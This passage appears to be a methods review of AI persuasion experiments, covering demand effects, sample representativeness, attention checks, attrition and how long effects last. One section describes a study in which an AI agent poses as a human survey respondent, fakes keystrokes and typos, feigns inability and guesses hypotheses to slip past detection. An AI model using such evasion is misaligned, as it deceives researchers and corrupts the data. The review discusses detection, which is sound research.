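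Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books they had promoted and offered participants the same choice again. The share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, compared with 1.2 points in the search condition. The researchers interpret the fall as a reaction against manipulation. It could also be a demand effect, because participants who have just learned that a chatbot steered them may think they are supposed to change their minds.

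Influencing which e-book someone chooses is also easier than changing their political opinion. Participants wanted to find a book, had no prior commitment to any of the titles, and would keep the one they chose. Someone who strongly opposes a policy has more to give up by agreeing with a chatbot, and may be more tempted to say they agree without changing their mind.

### Neutral chats and unidentified partners

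Comparing the persuasion group with a control group that chats about a neutral topic removes any demand effect that comes from taking part in an AI study or seeing the same question twice. The difference between the groups still includes the pressure to answer in a particular direction, because a chatbot that talks about gardening gives control participants no clue about which answer is expected.

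A better control for this purpose would be a chatbot that states a position, asks participants to agree and gives no reasons. Comparing it with a neutral chat would show how much participants change their answers just because they know which position they have been asked to take.

Hiding whether the partner is a human or an AI doesn't solve this problem either, since participants can still see which side the partner is arguing. It does help with comparisons between AI and human persuaders. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI might guess that the study was about the power of AI and answer accordingly, while those who knew they were talking to a person might feel more obliged to be kind.

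Hackenburg and colleagues hid the partner's identity in this way, but many participants could probably guess it from the unrestricted AI's long, instant replies. It is unclear whether such guesses would raise or lower the AI's measured persuasiveness.

### Comparing two persuaders

A comparison between two persuaders is safer than a comparison with a control group because both persuaders reveal which answer they want. If the demand effects are equal, they cancel out:

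(P_AI + D) − (P_human + D) = P_AI − P_human

Suppose the AI really persuades people by 9 points, the human persuades them by 4, and politeness adds 4 points in both groups. The study will report effects of 13 and 8 points compared with the control group. Both are too high, but the 5-point gap between them is correct. A percentage comparison would be wrong, because the AI would appear 63% more persuasive than the human when it is really 125% more persuasive.

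In Study 1, laypeople moved attitudes 4.7 percentage points more than the neutral chat did, and AI moved them 8.2 points more than laypeople did. Even if the laypeople's entire effect came from demand effects (participants saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear), demand effects of the same size would still leave AI with 8.2 points of real persuasion. Demand effects could explain AI's lead only if participants were much more eager to please the AI than to please a human arguing for the same policy.

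A similar argument applies to the AIs that Lin and colleagues told to avoid facts and evidence. These AIs still openly supported their candidates. In one sample message, the AI compared the economy to a garden and Mark Carney to a skilled gardener, and urged the participant to vote. If knowing which side the AI is on were enough to make participants say what they think researchers want to hear, this demand effect should have been as large in these conversations as in the ordinary ones. But the gap between the rival AIs shrank by more than half, to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. Leaving aside chance error, this kind of demand effect could therefore account for no more than these remaining gaps.

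Both calculations assume that a strong argument creates no more demand than a weak one. That may be wrong, since people might find it awkward to keep their answer at 40 after a partner has answered all their objections, but easy after a conversation about gardens. Two similar chatbots with similar prompts are less likely to differ in the demand they create, so comparisons between models are probably the least vulnerable to it.

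### Randomizing the cue in an AI study

The main comparisons in these AI experiments vary the persuader, the model, the prompt or the side it argues for, but not what participants believe the researchers want. An AI study could vary this by telling a random half of both the persuasion and control groups that the researchers expect people to keep their original opinions. If the persuasive effect stayed the same, and participants could later recall being told this, demand would be a much less plausible explanation for the effect.

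Such a study would need about 8,800 people in four groups to detect a 2-point change in the effect, under the assumptions used earlier to calculate sample sizes for comparing models. The experiments on 707 issue stances had several times as many participants.

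## Do results from online panels hold for a national population?

Even participants who answer sincerely may react to a chatbot differently from people who never take paid surveys. Many AI persuasion studies recruit through Prolific, an opt-in panel whose members apply to join and choose which studies to take. For a probability sample, researchers instead draw phone numbers or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so each person covered has a known chance of being invited. The US panel KnowledgePanel recruits this way and gives internet access to members who lack it.

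Researchers can use quotas to make an opt-in sample look more like the country. If a fifth of adults are over 65, they close the study to that age group once it has filled a fifth of the places. A "nationally representative" sample on Prolific is a quota sample matched to census figures on a few characteristics, typically age, sex and ethnicity. Within each group, the participants are still people who joined Prolific and accepted that study.

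The label "representative" may also apply to only some of the people in a study. In Study 1 of the experiments with debaters, the 132 laypeople who did the persuading were a UK-representative Prolific sample. The people they tried to persuade had to be adults and fluent in English.

Probability samples appear to be absent from research on AI persuasion, or at least very rare. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from other survey experiments, which researchers have run on both probability samples and online panels.

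### The same experiment on two samples

Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, compared the results of 20 experiments run on both MTurk and national probability samples. The effects in the two samples had a correlation of 0.75, which is a close match in ranking but doesn't show whether the effects were the same size. The correlation would be 1 even if every effect on MTurk were twice the national one.

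Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, also examined effect size. They reanalysed 27 pairs of experiments, each made up of an original study on a nationally representative sample and a replication on MTurk, with 101,745 responses in total. They estimated effects separately for 16 subgroups defined by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race, and calculated how steeply the national effects rose with the MTurk effects.

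With a slope of 1, two effects that differed by 0.10 SD on MTurk would also differ by 0.10 SD nationally. The slopes ranged from 0.71 for liberals to 1.01 for moderates, with a median of about 0.88. Fifteen of the 16 slopes were below 1, so large effects on MTurk may be slightly smaller nationally, but the confidence interval excluded 1 only for conservatives.

Effects differed significantly between the two samples in 59 of 393 subgroup comparisons (15%). Chance alone would produce about 5%, so the samples were not interchangeable. But Coppock and colleagues never found significant effects in opposite directions.

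There are two possible reasons for such a close match. The treatments may have affected nearly everyone by about the same amount, in which case it hardly matters who takes part. Or some people may have been much easier to influence than others, but about as common on MTurk as in the country. In the second case, a treatment that moved older people more than younger people in the national sample should have done the same on MTurk.

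Within a given study, the subgroups with the largest effects in one sample were usually not those with the largest effects in the other, and most subgroup effects were close to the study's overall average. Coppock and colleagues therefore favour the explanation that results carry over because effects differ little between groups. Experiments whose effects do differ between groups should carry over less well. In 2014, the political scientists Yanna Krupnikov and Adam Levine found a correlation of only 0.41 between MTurk and YouGov samples in experiments chosen with such differences in mind.

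How far this applies to chatbots is uncertain. All 27 pairs took place online with US residents, and the researchers could compare only rough categories such as "white" and "nonwhite". Conversations also give people more opportunity to differ, because what they type affects what they read. The available evidence is fairly reassuring, however. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 participant characteristics affected AI's advantage over human persuaders. After correction for multiple tests, only starting opinion and prior knowledge of the issue did. AI's effect compared with a neutral chat could still vary more than its advantage over humans.

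### Reweighting a sample

If effects do vary between groups, researchers can correct for an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Suppose younger people are overrepresented in a study and also easier to persuade:

| | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 14 points |
| 50 and over | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 6 points |

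Each person's weight is their age group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Without weights, the average effect is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 6 = 12.4 points. With weights, it is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 6 = 10 points, which is the national average if the people sampled in each age group respond like others their age in the country.

With two groups, the error in the unweighted estimate is:

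Bias = (s − p)(τ₁ − τ₂) = (0.8 − 0.5)(14 − 6) = 2.4 points

Here s and p are the first group's shares of the sample and the population, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the effects in the two groups. The bias is zero if either bracket is zero. Quotas set the first bracket to zero, and the second was usually small in the experiments that Coppock and colleagues studied.

Weighting makes estimates less precise, because a few participants receive large weights. The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each participant's weight. In this example, 1,000 weighted participants give about the same precision as 640 unweighted ones.

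Weights help only if they use characteristics that affect how much people's opinions change. For AI persuasion, starting opinion and knowledge of the issue probably matter more than age or sex. The census doesn't record opinions on issues such as bus fares, but researchers could ask the pretest questions in a short survey of a probability sample and weight the chatbot study to match the answers. That would be much cheaper than having the probability sample talk to a chatbot.

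### Willingness to chat with an AI for pay

Weights cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, or for people who are missing altogether. Suppose that only some people in each age group would ever agree to talk to an AI for pay, and that these people are easier to persuade:

| | Would take part | Effect on them | Effect on the others | Average for the age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40% | 14 points | 4 points | 8.0 points |
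| 50 and over | 20% | 6 points | 2 points | 2.8 points |

The national average is now 5.4 points, but the weighted estimate is still 10, because giving older participants more weight only increases the influence of older people who were willing to take part. Quotas would have the same problem, and it could go unnoticed even if the sample matched the census perfectly.

The error could also be in the opposite direction. People who avoid chatbots may be harder to persuade because they distrust them, or easier to persuade because they are less used to a chatbot's fluent arguments.

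A probability sample would reduce the problem but not remove it, because people can refuse the invitation or leave when they learn that they have to chat with an AI. Researchers could study reluctant people by randomly offering some invitees £3 and others £15. If the higher payment brought in many more people and the average effect stayed the same, reluctance would probably be less of a concern. Researchers would still learn nothing about people who refuse regardless of the payment.

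### What attention checks catch

Opt-in panels also attract people who click through surveys as fast as they can. An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer correctly, such as an instruction to select "strongly disagree". It catches careless reading at that moment, but misses people who stop paying attention later or who read carefully but lie about their age.

Excluding inattentive people changes which effect a study estimates. If a fifth of participants ignore the chatbot and don't change their views, while the rest shift by 10 points, the average effect is 8 points for everyone and 10 points for attentive people. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed an engagement screener graded by GPT-4, so their estimates are closer to the effect on attentive people.

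Researchers should place attention checks before the treatment, because excluding people who fail a later one can cause post-treatment bias. Suppose 100 people talk to an AI about a policy, and their support would have averaged 50 without persuasion. Ten of them are opponents whose support is at 20. They get annoyed with the AI, don't change their minds and rush through the rest of the survey. The other 90 move up by 10 points, so the true average effect is 9. If a later check excludes the ten opponents, the remaining 90 average about 63. Comparing them with a control group that averages 50 and loses no one to the check gives an estimated effect of about 13.

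If the ten fail the check and the researchers exclude them, the persuasion group's average rises from 59 to 63.3. People like them remain in the control group, which still averages 50, so the effect appears to be 13.3 points. Adjusting for the pretest would remove most of the error, but the estimate would still be 10 points instead of 9.

Excluding a few inattentive participants can noticeably change a result. The supplement to *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* gives results with and without the 13 of 554 participants who failed an attention check. On a 0 to 100 scale, the chatbot presented as an AI reduced confidence in the belief by 7.9 points more than the control condition did, and by 7.8 points more when those 13 were excluded. But excluding them widened the difference between that chatbot and the one that posed as a human, which reduced confidence more, from 5.9 to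 6.5 points. Seven of the 13 had talked to the "human" chatbot, and their confidence had fallen by less than 2 points on average, compared with 13 points for everyone who talked to it.

Payment also makes participants more attentive than they would be in ordinary life. At £12 an hour, participants earned about £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation with a persuader. Even a representative sample would still estimate how people across the country respond when they are paid to read every message.

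### AI agents that pass the checks

Attention checks rely on the assumption that anyone who reads and answers sensibly is a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys without human help. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini model and is given an invented persona with an age, income and level of education. It keeps a record of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, and types replies one key at a time, with spelling mistakes.

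The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials with 20 standard attention checks. Westwood also gave it tasks that are easy for an AI but too hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution or writing code in an old programming language. It declined 97.7% of them, much as a person would.

It was also good at guessing what researchers wanted to find. In a version of the military force experiment that Mummolo and Peterson used, it identified the purpose in 85% or 96% of trials, depending on the condition. Only about a third of their human participants picked the correct hypothesis.

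Random assignment spreads such agents across the persuasion and control groups, but they still affect the result. If a share q of the "participants" in each group are agents, then:

Measured effect = (1 − q) × effect on people + q × effect on agents

| Share of agents | Measured effect if agents never move | Measured effect if agents move 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 11.5 |
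| 16% | 8.4 | 14.8 |

The table assumes that people move 10 points. The last column is for agents that guess the hypothesis and exaggerate their answers to confirm it. If one participant in a hundred is such an agent, it hardly matters for a comparison with a neutral chat, but it could matter when two chatbots differ by half a point.

### How common is AI use among participants?

Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, but not that many agents do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that he tested single surveys. To earn money on a panel such as Prolific, an agent would also need an account with a credible history. Panels track how members behave across surveys, check their devices and look for unusual patterns among accounts. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's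 paper rejected the reply.

On Prolific, a more common problem is participants using AI to help them answer. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of Prolific participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found AI-assisted responses in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk, and found no agents that operate a web browser, but its surveys had only 250 participants in total.

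Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a larger search for non-human responses, funded by Prolific. The study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from older scripted bots, since modern chatbots did better than people on nearly all the quality measures.

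In a validation test, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. With 124 people, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%, so the responses flagged at the 12 companies could all be false alarms. The test used ordinary chatbots and an agent that Prolific had built, so agents designed to avoid detection could also have gone unnoticed. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool because Prolific has not released it.

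*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than guessing against agents that imitated a whole respondent. These agents left traces in their behaviour, and combining the traces improved detection, although a targeted prompt could hide any single one.

Simple countermeasures against participants' use of AI have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin found that measures such as asking people not to use AI and blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data. They recommend recording keystrokes. Hackenburg and colleagues also blocked copying and pasting, but participants could still retype a chatbot's answer, and Westwood's agent types its own answers.

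Some apparent bots are people lying about where they live. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, researcher Leib Litman traced many apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and took surveys for money. He also found people trading MTurk worker IDs on Facebook. If they join a study of US opinion, they will still be counted as Americans after the sample is weighted by age and sex. Samples recruited through random phone numbers or addresses are much harder to infiltrate, and Westwood considers them probably immune to AI agents.

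### Other countries and languages

A representative sample of one country doesn't show how people in another would respond. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, ran their experiments entirely in Hebrew. They recruited 200 people aged 18 to 50 through public online groups and asked them five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Participants then either discussed the questions on Telegram with GPT-4 or another person, or read paragraphs written by one or the other. They knew in advance whether it would be GPT-4 or a person.

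| | Conversation | Written paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19.2% of answers changed | 18.4% |
| Human | 23.6% | 21.2% |

Havin and Kleinman tested whether these shares of changed answers were above zero and concluded that AI persuasion generalizes across languages and cultures. But some people change a yes-or-no answer when asked again, even if they haven't heard any arguments, and the study had no control group to measure how many. A share also can't fall below zero, so this test provides little evidence of persuasion.

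Another comparison in the study is more convincing. The researchers randomized the opinions GPT-4 expressed, so chance determined whether it agreed with a participant. People who talked with GPT-4 changed their answers more often when it had disagreed with them. Random changes of mind would not produce that pattern, so GPT-4 probably did persuade some people in Hebrew.

The study had no English-language condition, so it can't show whether GPT-4 persuaded participants as much as it would have in English. It was also too small to establish that GPT-4 and humans were equally persuasive. With 50 people answering five questions in each condition, it could easily have missed a difference of 7 percentage points.

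Countries are difficult to compare even when the studies use similar methods. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, the gap between AIs arguing for rival candidates was much larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States, but the candidates and campaigns also differed. To isolate the effect of language, researchers could randomly assign bilingual people in one country to discuss the same issue in either language. To compare countries, they would need to use the same issue, model and recruitment method in each, and adjust for differences in starting opinion.

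## How long do the effects last, and how is that measured?

Panels such as Prolific let researchers invite the same people back weeks or months after a conversation. In the follow-up, the persuasion and control groups answer the opinion question again without a new message, and the difference between their average answers is the effect remaining at that point. The control group is still necessary because the news may have changed everyone's opinion in the meantime.

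Some participants don't return for the follow-up survey, and those who do may have reacted differently to the original conversation from those who don't. Suppose an AI moved 1,000 people by 12 points on average, with the 600 who later return having moved by 8 points and the other 400 by 18. If the effect among the returners is now 4 points, they have kept half of their original shift, but comparing 4 with the full group's 12 would suggest that only a third remains. Researchers should therefore recalculate the immediate effect using only the people who return.

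In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their experiments with debaters and canvassers to another survey. About 69% of the participants in Studies 1 to 3 (2,782 people) answered, a median of 10 months after their conversation. Among these respondents, AI's effect on the 0 to 100 scale had fallen from 12.9 pp immediately after the conversation to 1.9 pp (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9). The researchers had not published a plan for this follow-up in advance, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments, which left them less freedom to pick a favourable analysis.

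### The retained share

Dividing one effect by the other gives the share that has lasted:

Retained share = later effect / immediate effect

Hackenburg and colleagues report 14% for AI and 5% for humans. When the later effect is small, nearly all the uncertainty in this ratio comes from the top line:

SE(retained share) ≈ SE(later effect) / immediate effect

Dividing the ends of the confidence intervals by the immediate effects puts the share of the effect that remained at 3% to 26% for AI and −15% to 26% for humans, so the two shares could easily be equal. If both had kept 15%, AI would still lead by about 0.8 pp, which is within the interval of 0.5 to 2.4 pp for the measured lead of 1.5 pp. The researchers had thought that AI's effects might fade faster because its long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think of objections. They found no sign of that, although the human share is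 too uncertain to rule it out.

The retained share is even noisier when the immediate effect is small. If the immediate effect were 3 points instead of 12.9, the same error in the later effect would make the retained share uncertain by 48 percentage points in either direction.

Small studies can therefore produce impressive figures by chance. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a retained share of 102% after 14 days. Its 400 participants included a control group, and an AI encouraged the others to consider that they might be wrong. Given the confidence interval for the change since the conversation, the effect after 14 days could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the original. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people talked to a chatbot that tried to shift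 their moral judgments. The effect was larger after two weeks than immediately after the conversation, but the confidence interval at two weeks runs from almost zero to more than twice the immediate effect.

### What the AI follow-ups found

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found the most durable effect, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds. With the control group, it discussed an unrelated topic instead. In Study 1, the researchers asked participants about the belief again 10 days and two months later.

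The table compares this with three other follow-ups. All the effects are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Time since conversation | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | 16.8 | No significant change | Close to 100% |
| 707 issue stances, GPT-4o | 1 month | About 9 to 10 | About 3 to 4 | 36% and 42% |
| US election, gap between rival AIs | Over 1 month | 2.9 | About 1 | About a third |
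| Debaters and canvassers, AI | Median 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Debaters and canvassers, humans | Median 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

Belief in the conspiracies changed by an estimated 0.03 points between the conversation and two months later, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3. If that interval applies to the gap between the treatment and control groups, the effect at two months was between 86% and 114% of the immediate effect. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When Costello and colleagues assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect was 12.7 points, or 76% of the immediate effect.

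The two shares for the 707 issue stances refer to participants' first and second conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues report the same figures in *Science* as in their preprint. For the US election, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments by Lin and colleagues, answers critics who might dismiss the initial shifts as volatile by noting that a third of the effect remained. A third of the 2.9-point shift is still only about one point on a 100-point scale.

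The effects on behaviour also faded. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give part of it to Save the Children. By then, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect, and AI's lead had shrunk from 14.7 to 1.4 percentage points of the bonus (−2.2 to 5.0).

### Why do the retained shares differ?

Time is the most likely explanation for the difference between the experiments on 707 issue stances and those with debaters and canvassers, since both asked people in the UK about policy. The effect must have decayed quickly at first and then more slowly, because if people lost 60% of it every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment with a similar pattern, in which the effect of newspaper opinion pieces fell by about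 half in ten days and then held steady for up to a month.

The September 2026 survey wave can't measure how the effects changed over time, because everyone answered in the same month. The delay between the original study and this survey was about 10 months for Studies 1 and 2 and 5 months for Study 3, but Study 3 also had different human persuaders, so comparing the studies wouldn't isolate the effect of time.

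The reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted for two months, while opinions on policy lost more than half of their shift in one. Time can't explain this difference, since the effect that lasted was measured after the longer interval. The kind of belief may matter. Someone who believes in a conspiracy because of a particular photograph may have little reason to believe in it again after learning what the photograph shows. Opinions on policy rest on many considerations, and new ones keep appearing in the news. GPT-4 Turbo could also respond to each person's own reasons, and it argued for the view that most other sources support, so participants would rarely have heard that view contradicted afterwards.

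These explanations are plausible, but the experiments differ in all these ways, and also in their models and questions. Politeness could also contribute if it inflated the immediate effects. A fairer test would randomly assign people to discuss either a conspiracy theory or a policy, with the same model and follow-up date.

The choice of comparison can also make an effect look more durable. In the thesis *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5 argue for legal markets in human kidneys and followed participants for 18 weeks. Sheen concludes that the change lasted, because average support among people who had talked to the chatbot was 4.27 on a nine-point scale, up from 3.95 (p = 0.012), while support in the control group had barely changed. But the difference between the two groups' changes was not significant after seven weeks (p = 0.20) or 18 weeks (p =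 0.15). The difference at 18 weeks was 0.36 points, with an interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. That interval includes both zero and the immediate change of about 0.6 points, so the effect could have disappeared or not faded at all.

### Dropout and Lee bounds

Participants can leave during the conversation, before the posttest or between waves. Few people dropped out before the first posttest in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, but about 31% were missing months later. Sheen's sample shrank from 632 to 350. If dropout is unrelated to the condition, the comparison between groups stays fair but covers only the kind of people who return. Dropout that differs between conditions, called differential attrition, can bias the comparison.

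Studies with many sessions are especially vulnerable to differential attrition, because the treatment group has more to complete. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which did not measure persuasion, some of the 1,400 participants had 12 conversations with an AI over three weeks. Of these, 15.7% dropped out, compared with 10% of a control group that only had to complete two surveys. The paper reports no significant differential attrition (p = 0.36), but its test statistic fits a comparison of only the three AI conditions. Assuming all four groups were the same size, the difference in dropout between the AI groups and the control group has a p-value of about 0.01.

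Lee bounds show how much such a gap could matter. Here is an invented follow-up:

| | Persuasion | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Returned | 80 | 72 |
| Average support among returners | 60 | 52 |

The apparent effect is 8 points. But the persuasion group has eight extra returners, people who came back only because they had the persuasive conversation, and nobody knows which eight they are. The calculation tries the two extremes:

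1. The share to remove from the persuasion group is (80 − 72) / 80, or 10%, which is eight people.
2. Suppose the eight highest scores average 95. Without them, the group's average is (80 × 60 − 8 × 95) / 72 = 56.1, and the effect is 4.1 points.
3. Suppose the eight lowest scores average 15. Without them, the average is (80 × 60 − 8 × 15) / 72 = 65, and the effect is 13 points.

The effect therefore lies between 4.1 and 13 points, before allowing for chance error. This range applies only to people who would return after either conversation, so the effect on those who would never return is unknown. The method also assumes that persuasion changes people's willingness to return in only one direction. If the AI annoyed some people into leaving and interested others enough to stay, the return rates could be identical even though the groups who returned differed, and the bounds would not account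 for that difference.

Correcting for unequal return rates can erase a small later effect much more easily than a large immediate one. If 70% of one group returned for the follow-up and 66.5% of the other did, the correction would require removing the top 5% of the first group. With normally distributed answers and an SD of 16.8 points after adjustment for the pretest, this would lower that group's average by about 1.8 points. An effect of 12.9 points would fall to 11.1, but an effect of 1.9 points would fall almost to zero.

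In the September 2026 wave, return rates did not differ between the AI and human conditions, and AI's lead over humans remained when the researchers calculated bounds and when they reweighted the participants who returned. These checks do not cover AI's 1.9 percentage point lead over the control chat.

Another approach is to follow up with a random sample of the people who did not return. Suppose 700 of 1,000 participants return, and the effect among them is 4 points. The researchers pick 60 of the other 300 at random and pay them enough that they all answer. If the effect among the 60 is 1 point, the estimate for everyone is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 points. In practice some of the 60 would still refuse, but the gap in the data would be much smaller.

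### Remembering earlier answers

Answering a survey can change how people answer the next one, an effect called panel conditioning. A question about kidney markets may prompt someone to read about them. Comparing the treatment and control groups removes this effect if it is equally strong in both. Sheen's control participants also wrote a paragraph about their own view, so that the comparison would also account for the effects of reflection.

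Memory is harder to cancel out, because the two groups have different answers to remember. Suppose an AI moved people by 12 points and the real effect has since fallen to 2. If a fifth of participants remember their posttest answer and repeat it, the follow-up will show 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 points, twice the real effect. People are more likely to remember their answers after 10 days than after 10 months. In the study of conspiracy beliefs, people rated a summary of a theory they had described themselves, which they may well have recognized. The survey after 10 days could also have refreshed their memory before the one after two months.

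Randomizing the schedule would reveal how much this matters. Each of these three groups would contain both persuasion and control participants:

| Group | Asked straight after the conversation | Asked after 1 month | Asked after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes |

If the effect after six months is larger in group A than in group B, the survey at one month helped to preserve it. A larger effect in B than in C would mean that people were sticking to the answer they gave right after the conversation. Researchers could also measure how fast the effect decays by assigning each person a random follow-up date, which would separate the effect of time from differences between studies.

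### Repeated conversations

Someone who uses a chatbot every week could hear its arguments many times. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The effect would be 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and would level off at about 16.7. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which is doubtful if the AI repeats itself. In the earlier experiments that Baum and colleagues review, a second exposure to partisan news added less than the first, or nothing.

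Baum and colleagues tried to measure how effects accumulate. In their first experiment, 7,393 Americans read an article about legalizing marijuana from Fox News or MSNBC, or one about grocery shopping. A week later, 4,926 of them returned and read another article, and a week after that, 4,526 answered a final survey. In each of the first two waves, the researchers randomly assigned whether people could choose their article.

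Some effects were still present a week or two later. On an index of attitudes to marijuana, the first Fox News article had an initial effect of 0.14 and an effect of 0.22 two weeks later, though some people had chosen another political article in between. In a separate experiment, an MSNBC video increased the number of technology companies people wanted to break up by 0.49 at first and by 0.23 a week later. With an MSNBC text, the effect rose from 0.17 to 0.24. A rise like this is probably due more to chance than to growing persuasion, because the intervals for the two estimates overlap heavily.

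The test of whether effects accumulate was too imprecise to be informative. There were nine possible sequences of articles, and each had at most 148 people whose articles were randomly assigned both times. The effect of two Fox News articles could have been anywhere from −4.6 to 5.9 times that of one. Baum and colleagues calculate that even if two articles had twice the effect of one, a study would need 11,028 people across three groups, or 33,083 across all nine, to detect the difference. They conclude that experiments can't realistically answer this question for partisan media.

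That conclusion need not apply to AI, because its immediate effects are much larger. If a second conversation added 5 points to the 10 from the first, a study could detect this with about 180 people per group, under the assumptions used earlier to compare models. One group would have two persuasive conversations, another a neutral chat followed by a persuasive one, and a third two neutral chats. Detecting whether the second conversation still adds one point months later would take about 4,400 people per group, plus extra participants to replace dropouts.

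*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* compared one persuasive message about climate change with three, sent two days or a week apart, and followed 2,588 people for up to ten weeks. Repetition made the effect more durable only in the short term.

Evidence on repeated AI conversations is thinner. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults talked to an AI about the same topic once a week for four weeks. Their conviction in their original position changed little from week to week. But they rated it only after each conversation, so the ratings would miss any change during the first one. The study also had no control group, because everyone talked to an AI about their topic. The analysis includes 770 of the 2,545 people invited, and those who kept returning may be unusual.

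*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a more useful schedule of measurements. For four weeks, some participants discussed UK policy with an AI from Monday to Thursday and rated their support for the issue before and after every conversation. When someone returns to the same issue, the ratings before and after each conversation show how far their view shifted, and the first rating in the next conversation shows how much of that shift has faded. However, participants chose their own topics, so a study of whether effects accumulate would need to assign each participant a single issue and give a control group equally frequent neutral chats.

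## What happens when people hear both sides?

Someone who talks to a chatbot every week will probably also hear the opposing case from the news, a relative or another chatbot. Most persuasion experiments present only one side, and Druckman notes that studies of competing persuaders are rare.

One side's AI might move people 10 points towards a policy, while the other side's AI moves them 8 points away. If each AI has the same effect whether or not people hear the other, people who hear both move only 2 points towards the policy, and an experiment with just the first AI would overstate its side's net gain fivefold. That assumption needs testing. Election studies that assign some voters to one candidate's AI and other voters to the rival's don't test it, because each voter hears only one side.

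### Do the two effects add up?

The usual test is a two-by-two design, in which researchers randomize each side's message separately. This creates four groups. Here are some invented posttest averages on a 0 to 100 scale:

| | No AI arguing against | AI arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| No AI arguing for | 50 | 42 |
| AI arguing for | 60 | ? |

If the effects simply add, the fourth group will average 50 + 10 − 8 = 52. Any departure from this sum is an interaction between the two messages:

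Interaction = Y_both − Y_for − Y_against + Y_neither

Three possible results for the fourth group have very different meanings:

| Average after hearing both | Interaction | Effect of the AI arguing for, when opposed | Effect of the AI arguing against, when opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0 | +10 | −8 |
| 58 | +6 | +16 | −2 |
| 46 | −6 | +4 | −14 |

A study with only the "for" and "against" groups, like the election studies, would find the same 18-point gap in all three cases.

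Every participant in such an experiment should have two conversations, with a neutral chat replacing each side they don't hear. Otherwise, people who hear both sides also spend twice as long talking to an AI as people who hear one, and the effects of tiredness or extra reflection could be mistaken for an interaction between the two sides' arguments.

Under the assumptions used earlier to compare models, detecting an interaction of 5 points takes about 350 people in each of the four groups. With 100 per group, the 95% confidence interval would be ±6.6 points. Even if the fourth group averaged exactly 52, the true average could easily be 46 or 58, so a non-significant interaction in a small study is very weak evidence that the effects add.

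Effects can also add on one scale but not on another. In the earlier example of a very unpopular policy, support averaged 20 with an SD of 10, and a 10-point shift raised the share of supporters (people above 50) from 0.1% to 2.3%. Suppose a second AI lowers support by 8 points and the two effects add on the support scale. The share of supporters is then almost zero with the second AI alone and 0.3% with both, whereas adding the two effects on the share would predict 2.1%. A researcher who looked only at the share would conclude that the second AI had cancelled nearly all of the first one's effect.

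Once researchers know all four averages, they can estimate the net influence for any mix of exposure. If 40% of people hear neither AI, 30% hear only the first, 10% only the second and 20% both, the average is:

0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 42 + 0.2 × 52 = 52.6

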